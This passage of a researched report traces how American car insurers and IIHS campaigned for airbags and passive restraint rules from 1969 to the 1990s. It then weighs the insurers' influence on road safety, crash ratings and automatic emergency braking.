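In July 1969 NHTSA published a notice that it was considering a passive restraint requirement, and a full proposal followed in May 1970. When the comment period closed that August, Allstate was the only car insurer to have commented, and it asked for less than the government was proposing. NHTSA wanted passive protection at every seat of a new car from January 1973. Allstate suggested airbags for the front passenger alone in 1973 and for the other seats a year later. Haddon, who had left the agency in 1969 and now ran IIHS, submitted nothing, but his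 institute covered the subject in its newsletter and invited the officials behind the proposal to speak at its symposium.

The government then changed its mind repeatedly about when, or whether, cars would need passive restraints.

| Decision or proposal | Deadline for passive restraints |
|---|---|
| July 1969, first notice | January 1972 |
| May 1970, proposal | January 1973 |
| November 1970, rule | July 1973 for front seats |
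| March 1971, revised rule | August 1973 for front seats |
| October 1971, revised rule | August 1975 |
| March 1974, proposal | Autumn 1976 |
| December 1976, Secretary Coleman | None, but a voluntary trial |
| June 1977, Secretary Adams | September 1981 for large cars, September 1983 for all |
| April 1981, Secretary Lewis | September 1982 for large cars |
| October 1981, NHTSA | None |
| July 1984, Secretary Dole | In stages from September 1986 |

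Carmakers caused much of the delay. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company met President Nixon in the Oval Office and complained about the cost of safety rules. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman later testified that the president told him to have the airbag regulations stopped. The transportation secretary, John Volpe, objected strongly, but his department postponed the deadline by two years. In the meantime carmakers could fit an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts.

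### Why the rest of the industry joined in

Most insurers had been reluctant to challenge the carmakers, but in 1974 companies that made up the overwhelming majority of the car insurance industry supported NHTSA's new proposal. Albaum, who was on the IIHS board by then, attributes the change mainly to pressure on insurers' profits. Inflation was driving up the cost of repairs and medical care. After the 1973 oil embargo, Americans drove less and fewer died on the roads, so state regulators argued that insurers were enjoying a windfall and should cut their rates. In January 1974 federal officials froze car insurance premiums until mid-March.

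Fire insurers in the 1890s could tolerate high losses as long as they could raise their rates to match. Car insurers in 1974 could not count on doing that, so they had a stronger reason to reduce losses. Haddon and Donald Schaffer, Allstate's general counsel, persuaded the other companies that a passive restraint rule would help control costs. Unlike anything one insurer could do alone, a federal rule would reduce injury claims for the whole industry, while carmakers and car buyers paid for the equipment.

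### Research on the alternatives to airbags

Insurers had hired Haddon to turn IIHS into an active research and publicity organisation. Much of its early work tested the carmakers' main argument that belts protected people as well as airbags, at a lower price, and that the public could learn to wear them.

In 1972 the institute showed television messages about seat belts to half of the 13,000 subscribers to a cable network, as often as a major advertiser would. Those viewers wore belts no more often than the other half did. The institute also observed 5,600 new cars, about half of which had a buzzer and a light to remind people to buckle up. Drivers wore belts in 18% of the cars with the reminder and 16% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

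In 1977 carmakers paid for a publicity campaign in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and then surveyed drivers by telephone. The share who said they wore belts always or most of the time rose from 29% to 41%. IIHS watched drivers instead and found 13% wearing belts in Grand Rapids and 12% in Milwaukee, which had had no campaign. A later campaign in the Detroit area led to a similar dispute. The carmakers' group reported that belt use rose from 14.7% to 21%, but NHTSA's observers found no change in Detroit, which supports the insurers' researchers.

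Forcing drivers to wear belts worked better. In an IIHS survey, 44% of city drivers in cars with an ignition interlock wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8% in cars with only the buzzer and light. But drivers hated the interlock, and Congress banned the requirement in 1974. Belt laws had raised use sharply in Australia, though no American state had passed one. Haddon supported both belt laws and passive restraints.

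The institute had weaker evidence about airbags themselves. Its analysis of real frontal crashes found slightly milder injuries with airbags than with lap and shoulder belts, but there were too few crashes to rule out chance. In 1975 it also tried to answer the worry that an inflating airbag might injure a child. Its observers looked at 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping malls and found only 123, about one in 37, in positions where an airbag would touch them early in its inflation. Passenger airbags did later injure children and small adults.

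Insurers could also contribute information that few others had. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate, collects insurers' claims records. In July 1977 it reported that Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts had 24% fewer personal injury claims than Rabbits with ordinary belts, but warned that the finding was preliminary. Two years later it published a new comparison that showed only a slight difference, although this result was less helpful to the insurers' case.

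### Allstate's cars and advertisements

Allstate went further than its competitors. It bought airbag-equipped Mercurys from Ford and some of the first 1,000 Chevrolets that General Motors (GM) built with airbags. GM had left seat belts out of those Chevrolets, and Allstate installed them itself. By mid-1974 it had 450 large cars with airbags and was adding 75 Volvos, in the first road test of airbags in smaller cars.

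Allstate's fleet of 525 cars was too small to settle whether airbags saved lives. In 1975 GM reported 44 airbag deployments in 11,000 car-years of driving, or one a year for every 250 cars. At that rate, Allstate's fleet would have had about two deployments a year. The fleet could show that the equipment was reliable in ordinary use, and it gave Allstate first-hand experience to describe to officials and the public.

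Allstate also advertised airbags on television and in national newspapers and magazines. In August 1974, after the House of Representatives had voted 339 to 49 to ban the interlock and guarantee that buyers could choose belts instead of passive restraints, the company bought space in *The New York Times* and two Washington papers. The advertisement featured James Jonas, a doctor who believed that airbags had saved him and his wife in a high-speed collision. Allstate and IIHS lobbied against the restriction on passive restraints alongside medical and consumer groups. The final law banned the interlock but let the government require passive restraints, as long as Congress had sixty days to reject the rule. The transportation secretary had also opposed the House version, so insurers were not the only influence on the compromise.

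Allstate used its knowledge of insurance to challenge GM's research. Four GM engineers had reviewed 706 fatal crashes and estimated that airbags alone would have saved 18% of the victims, compared with 31% for lap and shoulder belts if everyone had worn them. John Trees, an Allstate actuary, told a Senate committee in 1973 that the sample was biased. About half the cases came from a GM subsidiary that insured cars against physical damage but did not sell liability cover. Its files would therefore contain too many single-car crashes, which are usually more severe. GM stood by the study.

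### What a discount could do

In September 1973 Allstate told the government that it would take 30% off the personal injury and medical payment parts of the premium for a car with airbags. Nationwide announced a similar discount in 1975. State Farm refused to offer one until its own claims records showed how much airbags saved.

A discount of this kind was a weak incentive because it applied to only part of the bill. Suppose a driver paid $300 for airbags and $40 a year for the parts of his policy that the discount covered. He would save $12 a year and need 25 years to recover the money. The discount also left out some of the benefit, because an airbag in one car can save money for the company that insures another. When another driver causes a crash, that driver's liability insurer may have to pay for the injuries.

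GM sold only 10,243 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, although it could have built 100,000 a year. It offered them only in large cars, and demand for those had collapsed with the energy crisis. A reporter for *The Wall Street Journal* found that GM and its dealers had discouraged buyers, and GM's president later admitted that the company "didn't really push" airbags. A study for NHTSA attributed the low sales to uncommitted dealers and doubtful customers but found no lack of commitment at GM itself. The discounts did not overcome these obstacles, but the low sales do not show how buyers would have responded to a well-promoted airbag in an ordinary car.

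### Insurers and the 1977 rule

William Coleman, transportation secretary under President Ford, decided in December 1976 that airbags worked and could save thousands of lives a year, but that the public would reject a requirement. He negotiated a trial in which GM and Ford would make several hundred thousand airbag cars available. Schaffer took part in the talks for Allstate, and Coleman obtained letters from Allstate, Nationwide and Volkswagen's insurance company confirming their discounts. The carmakers insisted on the right to withdraw if the government proposed a new rule. Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, proposed one within months, so the trial never began.

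By the time Adams issued his rule in June 1977, the insurers had given him an estimate of how much money airbags would save. Nationwide estimated savings of $32.50 per car if every car had them. This was apparently an annual figure, because Adams's department concluded that the savings would more than cover an initial cost of $112. Carmakers disputed that cost, which GM estimated at $193 and Ford at $235.

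Allstate also offered to sell GM product liability insurance, which would pay if a defective airbag hurt somebody, and to charge no more for cars with airbags than for cars without them. Car insurers rarely had a chance to deal directly with a carmaker. Manufacturers had argued that airbags would expose them to expensive lawsuits, and Adams cited Allstate's offer when he rejected that argument. An insurer's offer to cover a risk is better evidence of its opinion than a statement at a hearing, because the insurer loses money if it is wrong.

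Adams did not accept all the evidence the insurers gave him. He dismissed the IIHS comparison of airbags and belts as too narrow, and he rejected a newer GM study because it relied on the judgement of GM's own employees. When opponents in Congress tried to overturn his rule, insurers joined medical and consumer groups in a committee to defend it. The United Automobile Workers joined too, despite the carmakers' opposition. The Senate defeated the attempt by 65 to 31, and a House committee also let the rule stand.

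### The 1981 repeal and the study insurers paid for

The 1977 rule allowed either airbags or automatic belts. Adams's department had expected airbags in 62% of cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to put them in about 1% and meet the requirement with automatic belts in the rest. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, and a driver who detached one would be no better protected than a driver who didn't fasten an ordinary belt.

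American car sales had collapsed, and President Reagan had promised to cut regulation. In February 1981 his transportation secretary, Drew Lewis, proposed delaying the requirement for large cars by a year. The department conceded that the delay would cause about 600 deaths and 4,300 serious injuries. It later replaced these figures with ranges of 75 to 490 deaths and 1,800 to 11,600 serious injuries. Car insurers were the most active opponents of the delay. Allstate stressed that airbags were better than belts, while State Farm argued that the 1966 law did not allow the government to trade lives for carmakers' profits.

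The insurers answered the economic case by commissioning a cost-benefit analysis from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had served on President Carter's Council of Economic Advisers. He compared the price of passive restraints and the effects on the car industry with the value of preventing deaths and injuries. He concluded that the delay would cost society about five times as much as it saved, for a net loss of more than $200 million, and that repealing the rule would lead to a net loss of about $4.5 billion. The best option he studied was to delay the rule for large cars but bring it forward for small ones, and the insurers and IIHS then supported that option.

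NHTSA examined the study closely and disagreed mainly about how many people would use automatic belts. Nordhaus assumed 60%, while the agency thought usage could be anywhere from 15% to 60%. A 1979 survey had found that 81% of drivers used the automatic belts in Volkswagen Rabbits, when only 13% of all drivers wore belts. But the buyers of those Rabbits had often chosen automatic belts, so the survey was a poor guide to what other drivers would do.

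The insurers had paid for Nordhaus's work and wanted a particular answer, so it is useful to compare it with an analysis that had no sponsor. Richard Arnould and Henry Grabowski found large net benefits from automatic belts but essentially none from airbags, because airbags cost so much. Grabowski supported the insurers on the rule itself, telling an NHTSA hearing in August 1981 that it would be worthwhile even if people used automatic belts only 15% to 20% more than manual ones. By then, Nordhaus had produced a newer estimate that put the rule's net benefit at $2.5 billion. The economic evidence was therefore stronger for the rule as a whole than for airbags, which most insurers wanted.

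The government adopted the delay anyway. In October 1981 Raymond Peck, the new head of NHTSA, repealed the entire passive restraint requirement over the objections of senior staff. He reasoned that drivers might detach the automatic belts, and buyers would then pay about $1 billion a year for little extra safety. He did not estimate how many drivers would do so. Peck said he believed in airbags but wanted carmakers to offer them voluntarily.

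Peck persuaded Ford to help keep the technology alive by filling government orders. In April 1983 the government announced a plan to buy 5,000 compact cars with driver airbags, and a year later Ford agreed to supply Tempos. Ford hoped orders from private fleets would bring sales to 35,000, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader helped find buyers. Insurers were an obvious market for the Tempos because many of their employees drove company cars, as Allstate's had since the early 1970s. Fleet orders of this size could give a carmaker some experience producing airbag cars, but they were tiny compared with American car sales of several million a year.

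### Why State Farm went to court

Allstate had campaigned for airbags for a decade. The big insurers had informally divided up safety policy, with Allstate leading on airbags and State Farm on bumpers. But Archie Boe, Allstate's chairman, did not want to lead an attack on the Reagan administration's repeal.

Don McHugh, State Farm's general counsel, was willing to sue. Haddon had convinced him and the company's safety specialists that passive restraints were better than ordinary belts. McHugh then persuaded the chief executive, Ed Rust, that the rule would benefit both public health and State Farm's finances. The National Association of Independent Insurers, a trade group, also sued, and Allstate took part in the case. Albaum's account rests on interviews with Schaffer, McHugh and one of State Farm's outside lawyers. They were well placed to know the facts and had some interest in making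 their companies look good, but the story of Allstate's hesitation is not especially flattering to that company.

State Farm argued that the repeal was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not adequately justified. It said that if detachable belts were the problem, the government could have required belts that did not detach. The trade group added that the government could have required airbags.

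The government defended itself partly by pointing to State Farm's prices. State Farm wanted the court to accept that passive restraints would reduce injuries, but it would not give a discount for them until it had claims data. NHTSA argued that its own uncertainty about the rule was similar. Peck had already raised the issue at the August 1981 hearing, where McHugh had to explain State Farm's policy on discounts and Nationwide said that it did offer them.

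State Farm replied that it expected the rule to reduce losses but could not yet predict by how much, and that other insurers were already offering discounts. The distinction was reasonable, because an insurer needs a fairly exact figure to set a price, whereas a regulator only needs to know that the benefits are large enough to justify a rule. Still, State Farm's refusal to offer a discount without claims data weakened its position as a witness to the value of passive restraints. Carmakers, meanwhile, were waiting for demand before they built the cars that would produce that data.

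The appeals court in Washington ruled unanimously for the insurers in June 1982. It found no evidence for NHTSA's belief that detachable belts would not increase belt use, and it criticised the agency for ignoring obvious alternatives. The court later ordered the rule to take effect in September 1983, but withdrew that order when the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

### What the Supreme Court decided

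On June 24, 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, the Supreme Court rejected the carmakers' argument that courts should treat a repeal as leniently as a decision not to regulate in the first place. It held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation when it repeals a rule, just as it must when it adopts one.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to do so, because it had not even considered requiring airbags alone. The agency itself believed that airbags worked. Even if carmakers had chosen a poor type of belt, that did not justify abandoning the better technology without discussion. Justice Byron White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost".

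The justices split five to four on automatic belts. The majority thought NHTSA had overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so lazy or forgetful people might end up wearing one. The majority also thought the agency had not properly explained why it rejected automatic belts that could not be detached. Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues thought NHTSA had said enough about detachable belts. He added that a new administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one, provided it stays within the law.

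The judgment sent the matter back to NHTSA but did not require anyone to install an airbag. NHTSA could in principle have repealed the rule again with better reasons, but James Burnley, then the transportation department's general counsel, later said that the ruling had set such demanding requirements that rewriting the old justification would not work. Burnley was a Reagan appointee with no obvious reason to exaggerate the insurers' success. The lawsuit is therefore the clearest case of insurers changing the course of the airbag rule, although they did it by enforcing a law that Congress had already passed.

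### Dole's rule and a second lawsuit

Elizabeth Dole, who had become transportation secretary early in 1983, took charge of the decision. That August, nine representatives of the insurance industry, including McHugh and Schaffer, told NHTSA officials that they would consider further legal action if the government did not require passive restraints as soon as possible. After a trade magazine reported that White House officials meant to control the outcome, State Farm's lawyers wrote to Dole asking her to publish all contacts with the White House on the matter, but her department declined.

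Dole restored the requirement in July 1984. According to a Justice Department brief in later litigation, it was phased in over four years from September 1986, after which every new car had to have passive restraints. Carmakers could still choose automatic belts instead of airbags. Dole also included a clause cancelling the requirement if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the American population had passed seat belt laws that met federal criteria.

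This clause put insurers in an awkward position. Belt laws would reduce injuries and claims, and IIHS had long supported them. But if enough of them passed, they could end the requirement that insurers had spent a decade defending. Carmakers had an incentive to end the requirement, so they lobbied state legislatures to pass belt laws.

State Farm sued again. In September 1986 the appeals court decided it was too early to rule on the cancellation clause, because nobody yet knew whether enough states would pass qualifying laws. It left the rest of Dole's rule in place, including the choice between airbags and automatic belts. Many states passed belt laws, but too few of those laws met the federal criteria, so the clause never took effect.

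The rule gave carmakers a choice, and buyers increasingly preferred airbags. By the early 1990s manufacturers that had once fought airbags were advertising driver airbags to sell cars. In December 1991 Congress ended the choice with a highway law that required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

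## Did pressure from insurers make cars safer?

Airbags have saved tens of thousands of lives in the United States, and the crash ratings that insurers pay for have probably saved thousands more. Insurers' share of the credit depends on what carmakers, regulators and buyers would have done without them. Early airbags also killed nearly 200 children, a danger that insurers, carmakers and regulators all underestimated.

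### Who deserves the credit for airbags?

Airbags spread faster than the law required. Carmakers sold about 500,000 new cars with driver airbags in the 1989 model year and 2.3 million in 1990, although automatic belts would have satisfied the federal rule more cheaply. By the 1994 model year, 91% of car models had airbags.

The economists Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, attributed this growth to carmakers meeting buyers' demand. They found that buyers were willing to pay for airbags, and became more willing as they learned from the media and friends how airbags had performed in real crashes. Mannering and Winston concluded that the market had generally worked efficiently, which made them doubt the value of car safety regulation.

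In March 1990 two Chrysler LeBarons with airbags collided head-on in Culpeper, Virginia, and both drivers walked away, though only one was wearing a belt. Chrysler boasted about the crash in a television campaign, and IIHS documented it and acquired both cars. Helen Petrauskas, a Ford executive, told Albaum that news stories about such crashes did more to create demand for airbags than any company's marketing. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) gives advertising a prominent role as well. It also found that the cost of airbags fell dramatically once carmakers built them in large numbers, with little or no effect on car sales. During the long dispute over the rule, carmakers had tended to overestimate future costs, sometimes deliberately, by assuming they would make only a few airbags.

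Albaum replies that Mannering and Winston ignore the 1980s. Suppliers had entered the airbag business largely because they expected a federal standard. GM's airbag cars had sold badly in the 1970s, as had the airbags Mercedes offered in Europe in the early 1980s. Albaum thinks the technology would probably have disappeared then without government support, such as the order for 5,000 airbag-equipped Fords.

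Insurers also helped with an important compromise, accepting less protection for passengers to get airbags for drivers sooner. The government let carmakers meet the rule for a few years with an airbag for the driver and an ordinary belt for the front passenger. Ford wanted this period extended, and NHTSA indicated that it would probably agree if carmakers and insurers both thought the extension would improve safety. IIHS and its insurance industry supporters backed Ford, even though Allstate and State Farm had fought the carmakers for years. The extension encouraged carmakers to choose airbags because they did not have the staff to redesign their cars for both airbags and automatic belts in time.

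By 1991, when Congress considered requiring airbags, the decision was much less contentious. Insurers and IIHS took no position on the bill, and carmakers objected mainly to the timetable and to a law that named a specific technology.

Europe offers a partial test of the two arguments, because no European government required airbags. Mercedes, BMW and Volvo had offered driver airbags there for some time but attracted little interest. Most people in countries such as Germany and Britain already wore seat belts. Around 1990 and 1991, European magazines began reporting that airbags saved lives even among people who always wore seat belts. By 1993 manufacturers were using airbags to compete for customers, and by 1995 forecasters expected driver airbags in 40% to 50% of new European cars.

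Mannering and Winston therefore seem right that buyers did not need a mandate once they had good evidence that airbags worked. But much of that evidence came from American cars, which had airbags partly because of the federal rule. Mercedes was already selling cars with airbags in the United States by the 1985 model year, so airbags might have spread slowly from luxury cars without any rule. Insurers probably brought airbags into ordinary cars earlier than the market would have, mainly through the lawsuit that revived the rule, but nobody can say exactly how many years earlier.

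Side airbags are better evidence that the market made cars safer. Volvo introduced them in a luxury model for 1995, and by the end of 2002 about a third of new American vehicles had them, although no regulation required it. In 1999 NHTSA asked carmakers to develop a voluntary standard to protect children from side airbags. Adrian Lund, an IIHS researcher, chaired the group that wrote it in little more than a year. IIHS later estimated that side airbags protecting the head and torso cut drivers' risk of death in driver-side crashes by 45%. However, side airbags came from an industry that had already developed to make frontal airbags.

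### The effect on seat belts

The fight over airbags also increased seat belt use, because Dole's 1984 rule led carmakers to lobby for state belt laws. Belt use among drivers in 19 cities rose from 14% in 1984 to 51% in 1991. Albaum credits both the new laws and automatic belts. State Farm's lawsuit led to Dole's rule, but few cars had airbags before 1990, so the lawsuit may at first have saved more lives through seat belts than through airbags.

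However, Albaum reports that insurers and safety groups helped ensure that most of the state seat belt laws fell short of the federal criteria, so that the airbag rule would survive. Most of the laws did not let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and IIHS research soon showed that this made the laws less effective. By October 2003, only 17 states and the District of Columbia allowed such stops.

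This was potentially a large sacrifice. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, wearing a lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45%. In late 1994, 58% of Americans were wearing belts, compared with 92% of drivers in Canada, where police enforced the laws more strictly. If belted and unbelted people crash equally often, raising American belt use to the Canadian level would have cut front-seat deaths by about 21%. By NHTSA's later estimates, putting airbags in every car without changing belt use would have cut them by about 13%. The writer Malcolm Gladwell has argued that safety advocates neglected belt laws because they concentrated on passive restraints. That is a little unfair to Haddon, who supported both, but the criticism matters because raising belt use could have saved more lives.

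### Did airbags work as well as expected?

Regulators overestimated what an airbag could do by itself. The table compares NHTSA's 1984 forecasts with its 2001 estimates for drivers. The percentages show how much each form of protection reduces deaths compared with no restraint.

| Protection | 1984 forecast | 2001 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag alone | 20% to 40% | 14% |
| Airbag with lap and shoulder belt | 45% to 55% | 51% |

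Suppose a set of crashes would kill 100 unrestrained drivers. Airbags alone would save 14 of them, and belts alone about 45. Adding airbags to the belts would save about six more. The airbag turned out to be a useful addition to the belt, though early advocates had seen it as a replacement.

Insurers' estimates were somewhat more favourable than the government's. In 1993 IIHS found that driver airbags reduced deaths by 16% across all kinds of crashes, while NHTSA's estimates the following year were 8% and 12%, depending on the method. In 1994 State Farm, the largest American car insurer, published a study of 2,818 airbag deployments in its claims files. In crashes that caused at least $5,000 of damage, drivers with airbags were 35% less likely to suffer moderate or severe injuries than those with belts only. Drivers with airbags were slightly more likely to suffer any injury at all, usually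 a scrape or bruise. State Farm had refused to offer a discount for passive restraints until it had this kind of data.

According to a 2024 federal study cited by IIHS, frontal airbags saved 4,330 lives in 2019 and 70,059 in total. That is a large benefit, though well below some early promises. Science Serving Society, a website critical of the airbag mandate, cites an official claim that airbags would prevent 12,100 deaths, apparently each year. It also notes that front-seat deaths hardly changed between 1994 and 2002, while the share of drivers with airbags rose from 13% to 60%. This is good evidence against the original promise but weak evidence against the later estimates, which imply that such a rise in airbags would reduce driver deaths by only 5% to 7%. An increase in driving could easily hide a change of that size.

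A more serious objection is that people may drive less carefully when they feel better protected. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) tested this with data on individual drivers in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have airbags and antilock brakes, but neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues suggest that drivers responded to the extra protection by driving faster.

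One common way of estimating the lives saved by airbags would miss any riskier driving they encouraged. Researchers compare deaths in frontal crashes, where airbags help, with deaths in other crashes, where they mostly do not. Suppose 60 drivers of older cars without airbags die in frontal crashes for every 40 who die in other crashes, while for cars with airbags the ratio is 48 to 40. The researchers would conclude that airbags prevent a fifth of frontal deaths. If airbags also made everyone drive faster, deaths of both kinds would rise together and the ratio would stay the same.

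IIHS partly dealt with this problem in its 1993 study, which also compared death rates in airbag cars with those in earlier models without airbags. Faster driving would have affected that comparison, but the reduction in deaths was again 16%. The newer cars may have differed in other ways, so the result does not rule out riskier driving, but it does suggest that such driving did not cancel out the whole benefit. IIHS also observed drivers in four metropolitan areas in 1990 and found that those with airbags were as likely to wear belts as those without.

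### The children killed by early airbags

Albaum reports that airbags had killed 41 children by January 2004, but that cannot be right, because he also reports 61 deaths of infants and children by June 1998. NHTSA's *Counts for Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* lists 160 confirmed child deaths by April 2005. The final tally in NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) is 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Of those children, 166 died in crashes before 2004. Albaum's figures for adults are close to NHTSA's, so he may have dropped a digit from 141.

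An airbag has to inflate before the occupant reaches it, so it can kill someone who is touching it or very close to it. The 29 infants who died in rear-facing seats had their heads next to the dashboard. One five-month-old girl in California died in 1995 in a crash that changed the car's speed by less than 10 miles an hour, even though her seat was correctly belted in. Most of the older children killed were unrestrained or badly restrained, and braking before the crash had usually thrown them forward. Small women who sat close to the steering wheel were also at risk.

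The federal test made matters worse by requiring airbags powerful enough to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a rigid barrier. Many European airbags were 30% to 50% smaller, and small studies there found none of the serious injuries seen in the United States. Insurers had supported passive restraints because so few people wore seat belts, but designing airbags for unbelted people made the airbags more dangerous to children.

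By November 1996, NHTSA estimated that passenger airbags had saved 164 people. They had also killed 31 children and one adult. An insurer or regulator looking only at total deaths would still have favoured them, but they were killing more children under thirteen than they saved. That September, IIHS had reported that deaths of children under ten in frontal crashes were 33% higher than expected in cars with passenger airbags. NHTSA estimated a 13.5% increase for children under thirteen in all frontal crashes.

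IIHS had underestimated the problem in at least two ways. Its 1975 survey had found few children sitting in dangerous positions, but watching cars in ordinary traffic could not show where an unrestrained child would be after hard braking. In May 1992 IIHS opposed a carmakers' petition for a label warning that an airbag could seriously or fatally injure someone sitting close to the steering wheel. It argued that sitting there was dangerous in any crash and that the carmakers had not shown a need for the label. NHTSA later counted five drivers killed by airbags in crashes in 1990 and 1991.

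IIHS did disclose the danger once it had evidence, though. In October 1993 it reported the deaths of two children and five or six drivers and discussed ways to make airbags safer, although its headline called for "Concern, Not Alarm". Carmakers had warned about the danger to unrestrained children in the 1970s, but they still sold passenger airbags widely in the 1990s without solving the problem.

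Insurers then helped fund a campaign to put children in the back seat. Surveys found that the share of parents who carried infants in front fell from 16% in 1996 to 1% four years later. IIHS also joined carmakers in supporting less powerful airbags, while the consumer group Public Citizen worried that they would not protect unbelted adults. NHTSA's figures support the switch to weaker airbags. Passenger airbags in 1997 models killed 0.234 children per million vehicles per year, compared with 0.065 in 1998 models, many of which had weaker airbags. Parents' changed habits explain some of the overall decline in deaths, but probably not such a sharp drop between consecutive model years.

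### Crash ratings as pressure without law

IIHS began rating cars for crash protection in 1995. NHTSA had published results from its own crash tests since 1979, but in those tests the whole front of the car hit a flat wall. In the IIHS test, a car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a crushable barrier with only 40% of its front, as often happens in a head-on collision. Less of the car's structure absorbs the impact, so the space around the driver is more likely to collapse. IIHS measures how far parts of the car move towards the driver and what forces act on the dummy, and rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

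No law requires carmakers to do well in these tests, but a poor rating can reduce their sales. Carmakers have improved their ratings by strengthening the frame around the occupants, changing how the front crumples, and adjusting belts and airbags. IIHS reports that drivers of cars rated good in this frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Part of that difference may arise because careful drivers are more likely to choose highly rated cars, as Winston and colleagues found with airbags.

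Carmakers have sometimes improved only what the tests measured. In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which just a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier, and many cars with good ratings in the older test did badly. Carmakers then strengthened the driver's side, the side IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one performed well. IIHS started rating passenger-side protection the following year. Carmakers do respond to the ratings, but insurers have to keep changing the tests to get broader improvements.

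IIHS's *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, written for the programme's thirtieth anniversary, estimates that the ratings saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, or about 1,900 a year. IIHS calculated how many people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had stayed at its level in the year each test began. It tried to avoid taking credit for federal rules, for example by counting only vehicles with side airbags and electronic stability control once the relevant standards had come out. But the method assumes that carmakers would have made no further progress on the problems measured by the tests if the tests hadn't existed. Some would surely have improved their cars anyway, so the estimate is better read as an upper limit.

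### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. It appeals to insurers because rear-end crashes lead to many claims, and the IIHS has found that cars with the system hit the car in front about half as often.

In March 2016 NHTSA and IIHS announced that twenty carmakers had promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their new cars by September 2022. Carmakers faced no legal penalty for breaking the promise, but NHTSA expected it to bring the technology to buyers three years sooner than a formal rule would. By the end of 2023 IIHS reported that all twenty had fitted it to at least 95% of their new light vehicles, a much quicker adoption than that of airbags, which were argued over for decades.

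The promise set a low standard, however. A car could qualify by reducing its speed by 10 miles an hour in a single low-speed test. In 2024 NHTSA issued a much tougher rule and gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. Cars would have to avoid hitting another vehicle at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in the dark. Carmakers had willingly agreed to install a basic system, but their trade group challenged the government's tougher rule in court in January 2025.

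### Did insurers drive the long fall in deaths per mile?

Trout (2026), who advocates AI insurance, argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that car insurers helped bring about a 90% fall in deaths per mile during the twentieth century by paying for crash ratings and campaigning for airbags.

Airbags and insurers' crash ratings came too late to explain much of the fall in American road deaths during the twentieth century. There were about 18 deaths for every 100 million miles of travel in 1925, 7.2 in 1950 and 1.7 in 1997. Well over half of the fall came before 1950, when there were no airbags or crash ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its first ratings in 1995, too late to affect many cars that century. By the middle of that year, only 27% of passenger vehicles on American roads had a driver airbag. If each airbag reduced the driver's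 risk of death by 14%, airbags were then preventing about 4% of driver deaths.

Other safety equipment did more. NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts (The Regulatory Review, *Safety Standards Make an Impact*, 2015). Better roads, medical care and enforcement of drink-driving laws also made driving safer.

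Insurers may have had more influence on the improvements carmakers made voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) examined technologies covered by federal standards between 1968 and 2019. It attributed 63% of the net benefits to the government's requirements and 37% to equipment that carmakers installed voluntarily. Insurers' ratings and publicity could account for some of that 37%, but so could ordinary competition or the expectation of a future rule. Insurers also deserve some credit for the required equipment, since they campaigned for passive restraints.

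Better cars have not always been enough to reduce deaths. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* shows that the death rate rose from 1.08 per 100 million miles in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to 1.19 in 2024. The National Safety Council (2026) estimates that deaths fell by another 12% in 2025. Carmakers kept improving crash protection while the death rate was rising, so the increase probably had more to do with how people drove than with their cars.

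## Does insurance reduce accidents on the whole, or encourage them?

The insurers who fought for sprinklers and airbags may have been exceptional. Historians have less reason to write about insurers who only collected premiums and paid claims, so case histories probably make insurance look more useful for safety than it is. A fairer test compares similar people or firms under different insurance arrangements. Economists have been able to do this in a few cases, usually because a law changed in some states but not in others. Some of their results suggest that insurance reduces accidents, while others suggest that it increases them.

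### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

The best-documented finding that insurance reduces accidents comes from petrol stations. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied leaks from underground fuel tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana between 1990 and 2003. Most leaks begin when a steel tank or pipe corrodes. The fuel can then reach drinking water, and an average clean-up costs about $125,000.

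Federal rules issued in 1988 made tank owners prove they could pay for a leak, either by buying at least $1 million of private insurance or by joining a state fund. All three states set up funds, and owners preferred them. A typical fund charged about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its age or condition, and a tax on fuel paid for the rest. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

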